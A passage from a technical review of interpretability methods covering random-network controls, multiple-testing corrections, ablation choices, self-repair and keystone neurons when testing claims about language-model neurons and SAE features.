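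However, OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. A rule that uses no description and predicts 1 throughout those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227, although Chen chose this rule after seeing the data. Chen requires that the real description beat the best such rule and that a shuffled description fail to beat it. For 49 SAE features, Chen built a fairer test from passages cut at random points. On this test, rules based on a token's position scored close to zero, while Jev scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

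Swapping descriptions between random neurons is an easy control to pass, because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to legal terms will fail on a neuron that responds to dates. Researchers could make the control harder by swapping descriptions between neurons with similar top examples.

Shuffling labels works similarly. If a neuron seems to fire more on texts about sport, researchers can randomly reassign the "sport" labels many times and count how often a difference of the same size appears. But shuffling also destroys every other regularity in the labels, which can make the control too weak. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, where each quantity varies smoothly over space and time. Shuffled values are not smooth, so every quantity tested passed by more than five standard deviations. Text has a similar problem because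 neighbouring tokens usually share a subject, so researchers should shuffle the labels of whole documents rather than single tokens.

The control also has to repeat every step that could have produced the effect, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) shows in *What Would Falsify It?* Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a certain wrong answer, then looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented which answer the sentence had named. In one model, the fitted direction recovered this information with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. This was weaker evidence that the model used the information than it appeared, because intervening on a new direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

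Groups of neurons also need negative controls. If researchers pick the ten neurons that best predict a concept, they should compare them with the ten that best predict scrambled labels, as well as with ten random neurons.

### Trained and untrained transformers

The best-known comparison with untrained networks concerns SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input).

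| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Start of training | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Noise | Trained | New random noise at every token |

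For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 random features and then took the fuzzing test with marked tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. Only the noise version, in which a word has no consistent representation, scored near chance. Standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations were also often similar for the trained and random versions.

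In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The features themselves were quite different. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. In the version from the start of training, one fired on the word "papers", whether the papers were academic, legal or abrasive. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a feature's activations over tokens,

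$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random versions it was usually lower and did not rise. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the noise version had high entropy throughout. But only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning they responded to many different words and still fit their descriptions.

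Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks score so well, and leave open which matters more. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of the possible words and subjects, and random layers can preserve this. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

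$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The concepts now have new directions, but the same few are active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. The other possible reason is that random networks make activations sparser. In a small simulation, the researchers passed structured data and pure Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, and SAEs could then represent the outputs from noise almost as sparsely as those from structured data.

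### What the SAE result implies for neurons

The similarity in scores can't be assumed to hold for neurons. An SAE is trained on the random network's activations, so it can search for a direction that corresponds to "papers". The random network's own neurons are untrained, and most of them probably respond to a mixture of tokens.

Ordinary neurons also tend to score much lower than SAE features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o mini describe 100 neurons from each of several language models and then judge from the description alone which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in ordinary models averaged between 0.565 and 0.667, compared with 0.866 in a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. Most ordinary neurons do poorly on this test, so it does not give every unit a high score.

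Researchers would have to run the whole procedure on MLP neurons in both trained and re-randomised transformers to learn how much of a neuron's score comes from training. La Rosa and colleagues did this for image networks, and the untrained networks repeatedly received the same few vague labels.

An accurate description of a neuron does not show that training produced the behavior it describes. For example, "fires on the word 'papers'" could be correct for a neuron in a trained network, but a neuron in a random network could fit the same description. Researchers who claim that a neuron represents an abstract concept should report how many different words it responds to, along with the description's score.

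Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different control, which randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. When they kept the feature directions close to their random starting values, the average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This constraint was loose, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so training could still determine up to 36% of its squared length. The description score did respond to a stricter control, in which the researchers instead fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

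### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such false findings are common across interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

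The paper repeats the experiment with a BERT model whose weights are random. It compares the main components of each layer's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations are significant at p < 0.05, but they would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. However, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result is unlikely to be luck, because a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" is a good indicator of a review's sentiment.

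The proposed solution is to replace chance with random computation as the standard of comparison. Researchers run the same analysis on $B$ networks with random weights and count how many do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

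The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on random networks in any layer. Part-of-speech probes differed significantly from the control only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Its random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final trained layers clearly beat the control.

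A result that fails the test may still be correct. BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech, as the paper points out, but much of it was already present in the token embeddings. The sentiment probes also improved relative to the random networks in later layers, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference. The test measures what training added, which is what matters when researchers say that a model has learned to represent something.

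### Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons

The salmon's original problem is severe in neuron studies. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Suppose researchers test every neuron for an association with some concept and keep those with p < 0.001. Even if no neuron has any association with the concept, they should expect

$$458{,}752 \times 0.001 \approx 459$$

of them to pass. Correlations between neurons do not change this expected number, although they make the actual number less predictable. A paper that presents the ten best examples could easily fill its list with chance findings.

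Several corrections are available. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which limits the probability of even one false discovery. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q ,$$

where $i$ is its rank, $m$ the number of tests and $q$ the permitted share. Every neuron up to that rank counts as a discovery. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides the limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which makes it valid however the tests depend on each other. For Llama's neurons, that sum is about 13.6.

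| Correction, at 5% | Largest p-value allowed, if 2,000 neurons pass |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.00000011 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.000016 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.00022 |

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction when it matches single neurons to concepts, which is sensible for claims about particular neurons. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that limiting the share of false discoveries suits exploratory work better because it misses fewer real effects. Neurons in the same network are rarely independent, which favours the Benjamini–Yekutieli version of this approach. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it for this reason to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons.

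Choosing the best of many units also raises the score that chance can produce. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for single coordinates of the hidden state whose sign identifies a concept, using 50 example tokens per concept. A coordinate chosen in advance would score about 0.5 by chance. But when the researchers drew 50 tokens at random and took the best coordinate in the model, the score reached 0.63–0.65 in the top 5% of draws. Similarly, if 4,000 people each toss 50 coins, there is about a 9% chance that someone gets at least 40 heads or 40 tails, which corresponds to a score of 0.65. The best coordinates for real concepts averaged 0.85–0.88, well above the scores for random tokens.

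To test each of 458,752 neurons against random networks and reach the Bonferroni threshold, researchers would need more than nine million random networks. They can use far fewer if they record only the highest neuron score in each one. If a neuron in the trained model scores higher than the maximum from each of 20 random networks, its p-value is about 0.048, which already accounts for the number of neurons.

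Another protection is to select neurons on one set of texts and test them on another. Of 459 neurons that passed by luck, fewer than one should pass again at p < 0.001. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) used this method to look for properties of test questions that predict a language model's errors. A permutation test selected four properties in a controlled dataset, and all four also predicted errors on new data.

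The second set loses its value if researchers use it repeatedly. Eftekharizadeh therefore kept a third set for a single final test. Revised descriptions also require a third set. If a method fails the final test and researchers try others until one passes, that pass is no longer evidence that the method works.

A correlation can also be statistically significant but small. With 10,000 independent inputs, a correlation of about 0.053 is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for all of Llama's neurons, but such a weak link hardly justifies naming a neuron after a concept.

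### Language or script?

Corrections and new data protect against chance results, but they cannot reveal a confound, a second property that usually accompanies the concept. For example, Hindi is normally written in the Devanagari script, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters would look like a Hindi neuron no matter how many new Hindi texts it was tested on.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They first estimated how often each MLP neuron fires in each language and selected neurons with low-entropy distributions, such as one that fires often in Hindi and almost never in other languages. Earlier work had treated such neurons as specific to a language. The researchers then used software to convert the same sentences to the Latin alphabet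 and selected neurons again. If the neurons represented the language, the two selections should have been much the same.

Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was used to compare the selections. It was usually below 0.3 for languages with non-Latin scripts. The neurons for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with those for English, so the romanised text was not simply activating the English neurons. SAE features showed the same pattern.

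Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of this range. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members. Still, most of the supposed language neurons identified in one script were not identified in the other.

The low overlap is unlikely to come from an unstable selection method. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, which leaves the script unchanged, and the selected neurons stayed largely the same. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the similarity often exceeded 0.7. Unfamiliarity with romanised text does not seem to explain the low overlap either, because the larger models could translate much of this text and their neurons were still divided by script.

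The test is limited because software romanises Hindi differently from people. Repeating it on Hindi messages that people typed in Latin letters would show whether the neurons respond to that more familiar spelling. Researchers could also check whether the "Hindi" neurons fire on Marathi, which uses the same script.

The neurons that appeared in both selections are the best candidates for representing a language. A probe could predict a language's family, grammar and sounds more accurately from these neurons than from neurons specific to one script.

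### Is an untrained network the right comparison?

An untrained network can be too weak a control. Training changes the scale of a network's weights as well as their content, and Heap and colleagues found that models from the start of training resembled the trained models less than re-randomised models did. They suspect that scale was the reason. If a neuron scores higher than its untrained counterpart, training has made some difference, but that difference may have nothing to do with the concept in the description.

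Networks trained on a different task or different data provide a stricter control than untrained ones. Patil and colleagues compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For one equation, a probe recovered a key term from the network trained on it with an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks stayed below 0.08. The advantage therefore came from learning that equation. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, likewise uses random weights only as a reference. It mainly compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on code. For a neuron that supposedly represents court rulings, the equivalent control would be a model trained on the same text without the rulings, which is practical only for small models.

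In other cases an untrained network is too strict a control. If a description predicts a neuron's activations on new texts, it is accurate even if an untrained network has a neuron that is just as easy to describe. Someone who wants to use the neuron to detect a topic may not care whether training created it. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed control means only that researchers have not established the claim, because the model might still use the information in a way they did not test.

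*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that need no retraining. Researchers can randomise a single block, use a checkpoint from partway through training, or rotate a layer's activations at random. Rotation is especially useful for testing claims about neurons because it keeps all the information in the layer but replaces each neuron with a random mixture of neurons. If descriptions of the mixtures score as well as descriptions of the neurons, the layer may contain meaningful information, but researchers have no reason to prefer its neurons to any other set of directions.

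## Testing a neuron by changing it

A neuron's description can pass all these controls even if the neuron has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a neuron fires on all French text and nothing else, but no later layer uses the direction of its output vector. A probe could identify French perfectly from this neuron, but deleting the neuron wouldn't change the model's output.

Researchers have to change a neuron to find out whether the model uses it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) ranks possible conclusions from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information that a probe can decode, an effect of intervening, an effect specific to one behaviour, and an account of the mechanism. A description that predicts a neuron's activations shows only a correlation. Ablation can establish an effect and, with further controls, can show that the effect is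 specific to one behaviour.

### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing a neuron's activation removes the information it carried, and the new value has effects of its own. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the first effect "deletion" and the second "spoofing". For example, if a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes its information and also gives later layers a value outside its normal range. Those layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's normal role.

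| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can create an effect | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is a neutral value | It removes a constant that later layers rely on | The neuron is already near zero on the test inputs |
| Mean | The average is a neutral value | The neuron is always 0 or 10, so an average of 5 never normally occurs | The average keeps whatever the reference texts have in common |
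| Value from a random input | The other input is unrelated | It inserts misleading information about the other input | Both inputs happen to produce the same activation |
| Value from a matched input | The two inputs differ only in the feature under test | The inputs also differ in some other way | The feature affects the neuron equally in both inputs |

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average, or with its value on another text, removes only the information that varies across the reference texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every arithmetic problem, and the model needs this signal to start calculating. If the reference texts are all arithmetic problems, the average is also 5 and the ablation does nothing. Adding ordinary prose to the reference texts would lower the average and reveal the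 effect. A researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses the right digits may still prefer to use only arithmetic problems, because this leaves the signal to calculate in place.

Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{h \leftarrow c}(x),\, M(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_{h \leftarrow c}(x)$ is its prediction with the activation fixed at $c$, and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the difference between the two predictions. No constant contains information about the input, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

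They tested this method, optimal ablation, on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as using a value from a random input. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Zero ablation's ranking of the components also agreed least with the ranking from a test with matched inputs. Its rank correlation with that test was 0.59, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

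The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so these percentages may not hold for neurons. If a neuron is inactive on 99% of tokens, its average and its value on most random inputs are both close to zero. The first three methods in the table will therefore do nearly the same thing on the tokens where it fires. The choice of method matters more for a neuron with a large, steady activation.

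Swapping in a value from a matched input also lets researchers predict a specific wrong answer, as in the earlier test with years. General damage to the model would rarely produce that answer. However, matched inputs are hard to write for many behaviours, and the two inputs in each pair must give the neuron different activations.

### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also underestimate a neuron's effect because later layers make up for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

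Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads, using values from random inputs as replacements. They compared the change in the correct token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of the logit that comes straight from the head's output:

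$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Across several model families, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

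Some of this compensation needs no backup component. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and no other layer reacts, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{direct effect}.$$

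If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% difference in size offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this process may account for about 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can shrink the stream so much that the correct token's logit rises.

MLP neurons also help compensate for an ablation. Some of them normally cancel part of the output of earlier components, and they cancel less when an ablation reduces that output. A small number of neurons produced most of this effect on any one prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts.

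These experiments removed heads and layers, so they do not show how strongly models compensate for the loss of a single MLP neuron. But the final division affects a neuron's output in the same way, so a null result from ablating one neuron is weak evidence that the model does not use it. Compensation may be one reason Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL with the effect they predicted. To check for it, researchers can hold all later layers at their original values while they ablate the neuron. If the output changes much more than it did in the ordinary ablation, the later layers had been compensating.

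### Other roles, floors and ceilings

Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes all its roles at once. Suppose researchers zero a neuron that responds to both recipes and court rulings, then measure the loss on a general corpus. Worse predictions on court rulings will look like support for the description "recipes". Testing each role separately avoids this. For gated neurons, researchers should also ablate positive and negative activations separately, since the two can have opposite effects.

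The choice of score can also hide damage. In Huang's audit, GPT-2 Small scored 0% on simple addition and 99.5% on a copying task, completing a repeated list of four words. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could remove the components responsible for copying, see no change in arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that those components were specific to copying. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation could lower the probability of the correct word from 95% to 55% without changing any answers. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can show the damage in both cases.

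### Matching the random edits

Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so researchers need to compare the effect of removing the chosen neurons with that of removing random ones. The random set should contain the same number of neurons from the same layers, and none of the chosen neurons.

The random edit should also change the residual stream by a similar amount, and studies seldom check this. For a group of neurons in one layer, the size of the change on one token is

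$$\left\lVert \sum_k (h_k - h'_k)\, w_{\text{out},k} \right\rVert ,$$

where $h'_k$ is the replacement for activation $h_k$. Most neurons are nearly silent on most tokens, so zeroing 100 random neurons may change very little. Zeroing 100 neurons selected for their high activations could do far more damage simply because the change is larger. If no other neurons are active enough to match them, researchers can add a random vector of the same length to the residual stream at that layer.

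The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be, just as the number of random networks did. With 5 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05, and 1,000 draws can give one as low as about 0.001. Researchers who test many neurons also need to correct for the number of tests.

### Neurons edited to stop repetition

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used matched random edits to test a repair for repetition loops. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in these loops when they write long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, listed mostly correct names up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest.

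The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the repeated token, then tested edits on complete responses. They settled on zeroing three neurons in the E4B model and 1,062 in the 31B model. In E2B, they reversed and slightly weakened one neuron's output and tripled another's. In the 26B model, which is a mixture of experts, they switched off three experts instead of single neurons.

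They then tested each edit on new prompts and random seeds, along with five random edits of the same kind in the same layers. They ran the tests with and without thinking mode, in which the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each row below covers 48 responses per edit.

| Model and mode | Loops before editing | Chosen edit | Random edits, average | Random edits that did at least as well |
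|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, thinking | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 of 5 |
| E2B, no thinking | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 of 5 |
| E4B, thinking | 9 | 2 | 6.4 | 0 of 5 |
| E4B, no thinking | 9 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 of 5 |
| 26B, thinking | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 of 5 |
| 26B, no thinking | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 of 5 |
| 31B, thinking | 13 | 3 | 8.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 31B, no thinking | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 of 5 |

Overall, the chosen edit reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, but random edits also removed some loops. In the 31B model with thinking, the chosen edit removed ten loops and the random edits removed an average of 4.6. The reduction from random edits may be partly chance, or many different changes may disrupt loops. Either way, the 3 loops left by the chosen edit should be compared with the average of 8.4 left by random edits, not with the 13 in the unedited model. In the 26B model, random edits did about as well as the chosen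 one. In two other settings, the unedited model had no loops, so the test could not show a benefit.

The chosen edit beat all five random ones in four of the eight settings, but each of those results has a p-value of 0.17. Four or more such results would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the settings were independent, but they aren't, because the two modes of each model share the same random edits. Lazaridis and colleagues acknowledge that five draws are too few for a calibrated test.

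The edit that gave the paper its title generalised poorly. Reversing one neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 responses that the researchers had used to choose it. In 96 new responses, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five and causing three new ones.

Reversing a neuron also differs from removing it. When the researchers zeroed the three E2B neurons that seemed to promote loops most, 4 of the 13 loops remained, stuck on various constellation names. Other neurons could apparently sustain the repetition. A reversed neuron pushes against the loop, so stopping a loop this way shows what an edited neuron can do but is weaker evidence of the neuron's normal role.

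The final two-neuron edit did better on new prompts, but with thinking on, the number of responses that ended naturally fell from 44 to 33 out of 48. The rankings used to find candidate neurons were also unstable. For different loops on the same prompt, the lists of the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The results for E4B, and for 31B with thinking, are good evidence that these particular edits help, but they do not identify a mechanism for repetition.

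### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, report a much larger effect. They recorded activations while models answered four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four, then zeroed more and more of them, starting with the highest-ranked. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons reduced the scores on four benchmarks to zero. They call these "keystone neurons". They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention blocks, so the finding is not about MLP neurons alone.

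They ran unusually thorough controls on this model. The table gives results for two of the four benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH500 (mathematics problems).

| Change to the model | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Keystone neurons set to zero | 0% | 0% |
| Same number of random neurons set to zero | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| Same number, all from one type of weight matrix | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% |
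| Same number, chosen for large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% |
| 1% of all neurons, chosen at random | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| 10% of all neurons, chosen at random | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons fixed at an average value | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons fixed at their value on the first generated token | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons replaced by random ones from the same layer and matrix | 0% | 0% |

These controls show that the collapse does not come from the number of neurons, the type of matrix or the size of the weights alone, and that it does not depend on using zero as the replacement.

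However, none of the controls matches the size of the change. Ji and colleagues selected the keystone neurons for their high activations, so zeroing them removes far more activity than zeroing the same number of typical neurons. A random change of the same size might also break the model. The result with average values is surprising because keystone neurons vary little from token to token, so their averages should be close to their normal values. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the exact value at each token. Researchers should first check that the averages kept their signs, because the selection step averaged absolute values, which discards signs.

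Benchmark scores of zero can also hide differences in how badly models are damaged. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gives usable answers, even if it retains the relevant information. Qwen3 8B, like Llama, scored zero on all four benchmarks after losing its keystone neurons, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, while Llama's rose from 11.8 to 522. The claim that the models lose all their capabilities is therefore too strong for Qwen.

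Even random edits sometimes did harm. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3 8B lowered its MATH500 score from 94% to 64%, so a single random draw may not show the typical effect.

### Damage to other tasks

An edit that damages all of a model's abilities reveals little about any one of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore tested whether removing the neurons for one task also damages others. They studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

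For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. To find out whether the circuit mattered at all, they compared it with an equally large random set that excluded its members:

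$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

To measure specificity, they took the drop in a task's score when its own circuit was removed and subtracted the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits was removed. If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the others lowers it by 30, the specificity gap is 30 points. The other circuits are a stricter control than random neurons because their neurons were also selected for importance.

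Li and Subramani ran the whole study with two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated it with averages in place of zeros. They also built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

| Units and method | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |
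| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

Neuron circuits are therefore much more specific than circuits made of larger components, whichever replacement value researchers use. The gap may be wider with averages because they were calculated from inputs for the task being tested. They preserve what those inputs have in common, so removing another task's neurons may harm performance on the tested task less.

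Removing neurons specific to one task can still harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, when a task's own neurons were removed, addition lost all its accuracy, and the colour task and the two sets of science questions lost 55–72% of theirs. When another task's neurons were removed, these four tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy. The two science sets share many neurons, which accounts for some of this damage.

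Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences did not change the models' accuracy on them. Accuracy was 100% before the removal, so the models may have become less confident without changing their answers. The neurons that determine the name may also differ between sentences. Across tasks, typically about 4% of the top neurons for an example belonged to the task's circuit. So a circuit can be necessary and fairly specific while leaving out most of the neurons that matter for a particular input.

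A large effect can also fail a test of specificity, as Huang's audit found with attention heads. Huang picked the five heads that mattered most for copying in one half of the data and tested them on the other half. Changing them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.41, cutting its probability by about a third. Changing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.05, and none of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen heads. But when Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying, the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$). The evidence was weaker still in a larger run planned in advance ($p = 0.274$). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the heads did pass this test.

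### What an intervention study should report

At a minimum, readers need the following information to judge a claim that a neuron causes a behaviour:

- The exact unit, and the point in the calculation at which the researchers changed it. Huang found existing code that tried to zero one attention head but did so after the model had mixed all the heads together. The code's results had almost no correlation with those of the corrected version (0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Zeroing a coordinate of an MLP block's output would be a similar mistake, because it removes a little of every neuron.
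- The replacement value, the texts used to calculate it, and the result with at least one other value.
- The test inputs and the strength of the intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared an image classifier with a simplified version while swapping activations between inputs. The measures of agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 when the swaps were mild, and fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 when half the activations were swapped.
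- The score before the intervention, on a continuous measure as well as accuracy, with any floor or ceiling marked.
- The result of every random edit, how the researchers matched it to the chosen one, and how much each edit changed the residual stream.
- The effect on other tasks, including at least one that the model can do well but not perfectly.
- A confidence interval from inputs that played no part in choosing the neurons. By the conservative formula Asiaee uses, an accuracy measured on 200 independent inputs has a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points. If researchers check the result after every input and stop when they like, the simplest valid correction widens the margin to about 19 points.

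## Why estimates of interpretable neurons range from 2 to 90 percent

In 2023, OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL judged about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The two estimates differ in the model studied, the units counted and the rules for counting them. The other published results also differ in their units and rules.

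| | OpenAI, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Cammarata | Tigges and colleagues | Shone and Dunlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% of neurons interpretable | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 | About 90% of poles have one main job | Most neurons have one mode, or one that dominates | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the published example |
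| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole | Neuron, with its firings grouped into modes | What a neuron adds on one occasion |
| Activations | Top and random excerpts | Intervals from weak to strong | Mainly strong ones | Mainly the top and bottom 3% | Sampled cases |
| "One thing" | One description that predicts the activations | A hypothesis that a person can form | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | Firings with similar causes and effects in the network | Related concepts in the output |
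| Judge | GPT-4 | A human rater | Goodfire's own audit | Attribution and clustering | The J-lens |
| Control or comparison | Mismatched descriptions, in later audits | SAE features from the same layer | None given with the estimate | Random directions | Switching neurons off or moving their outputs |

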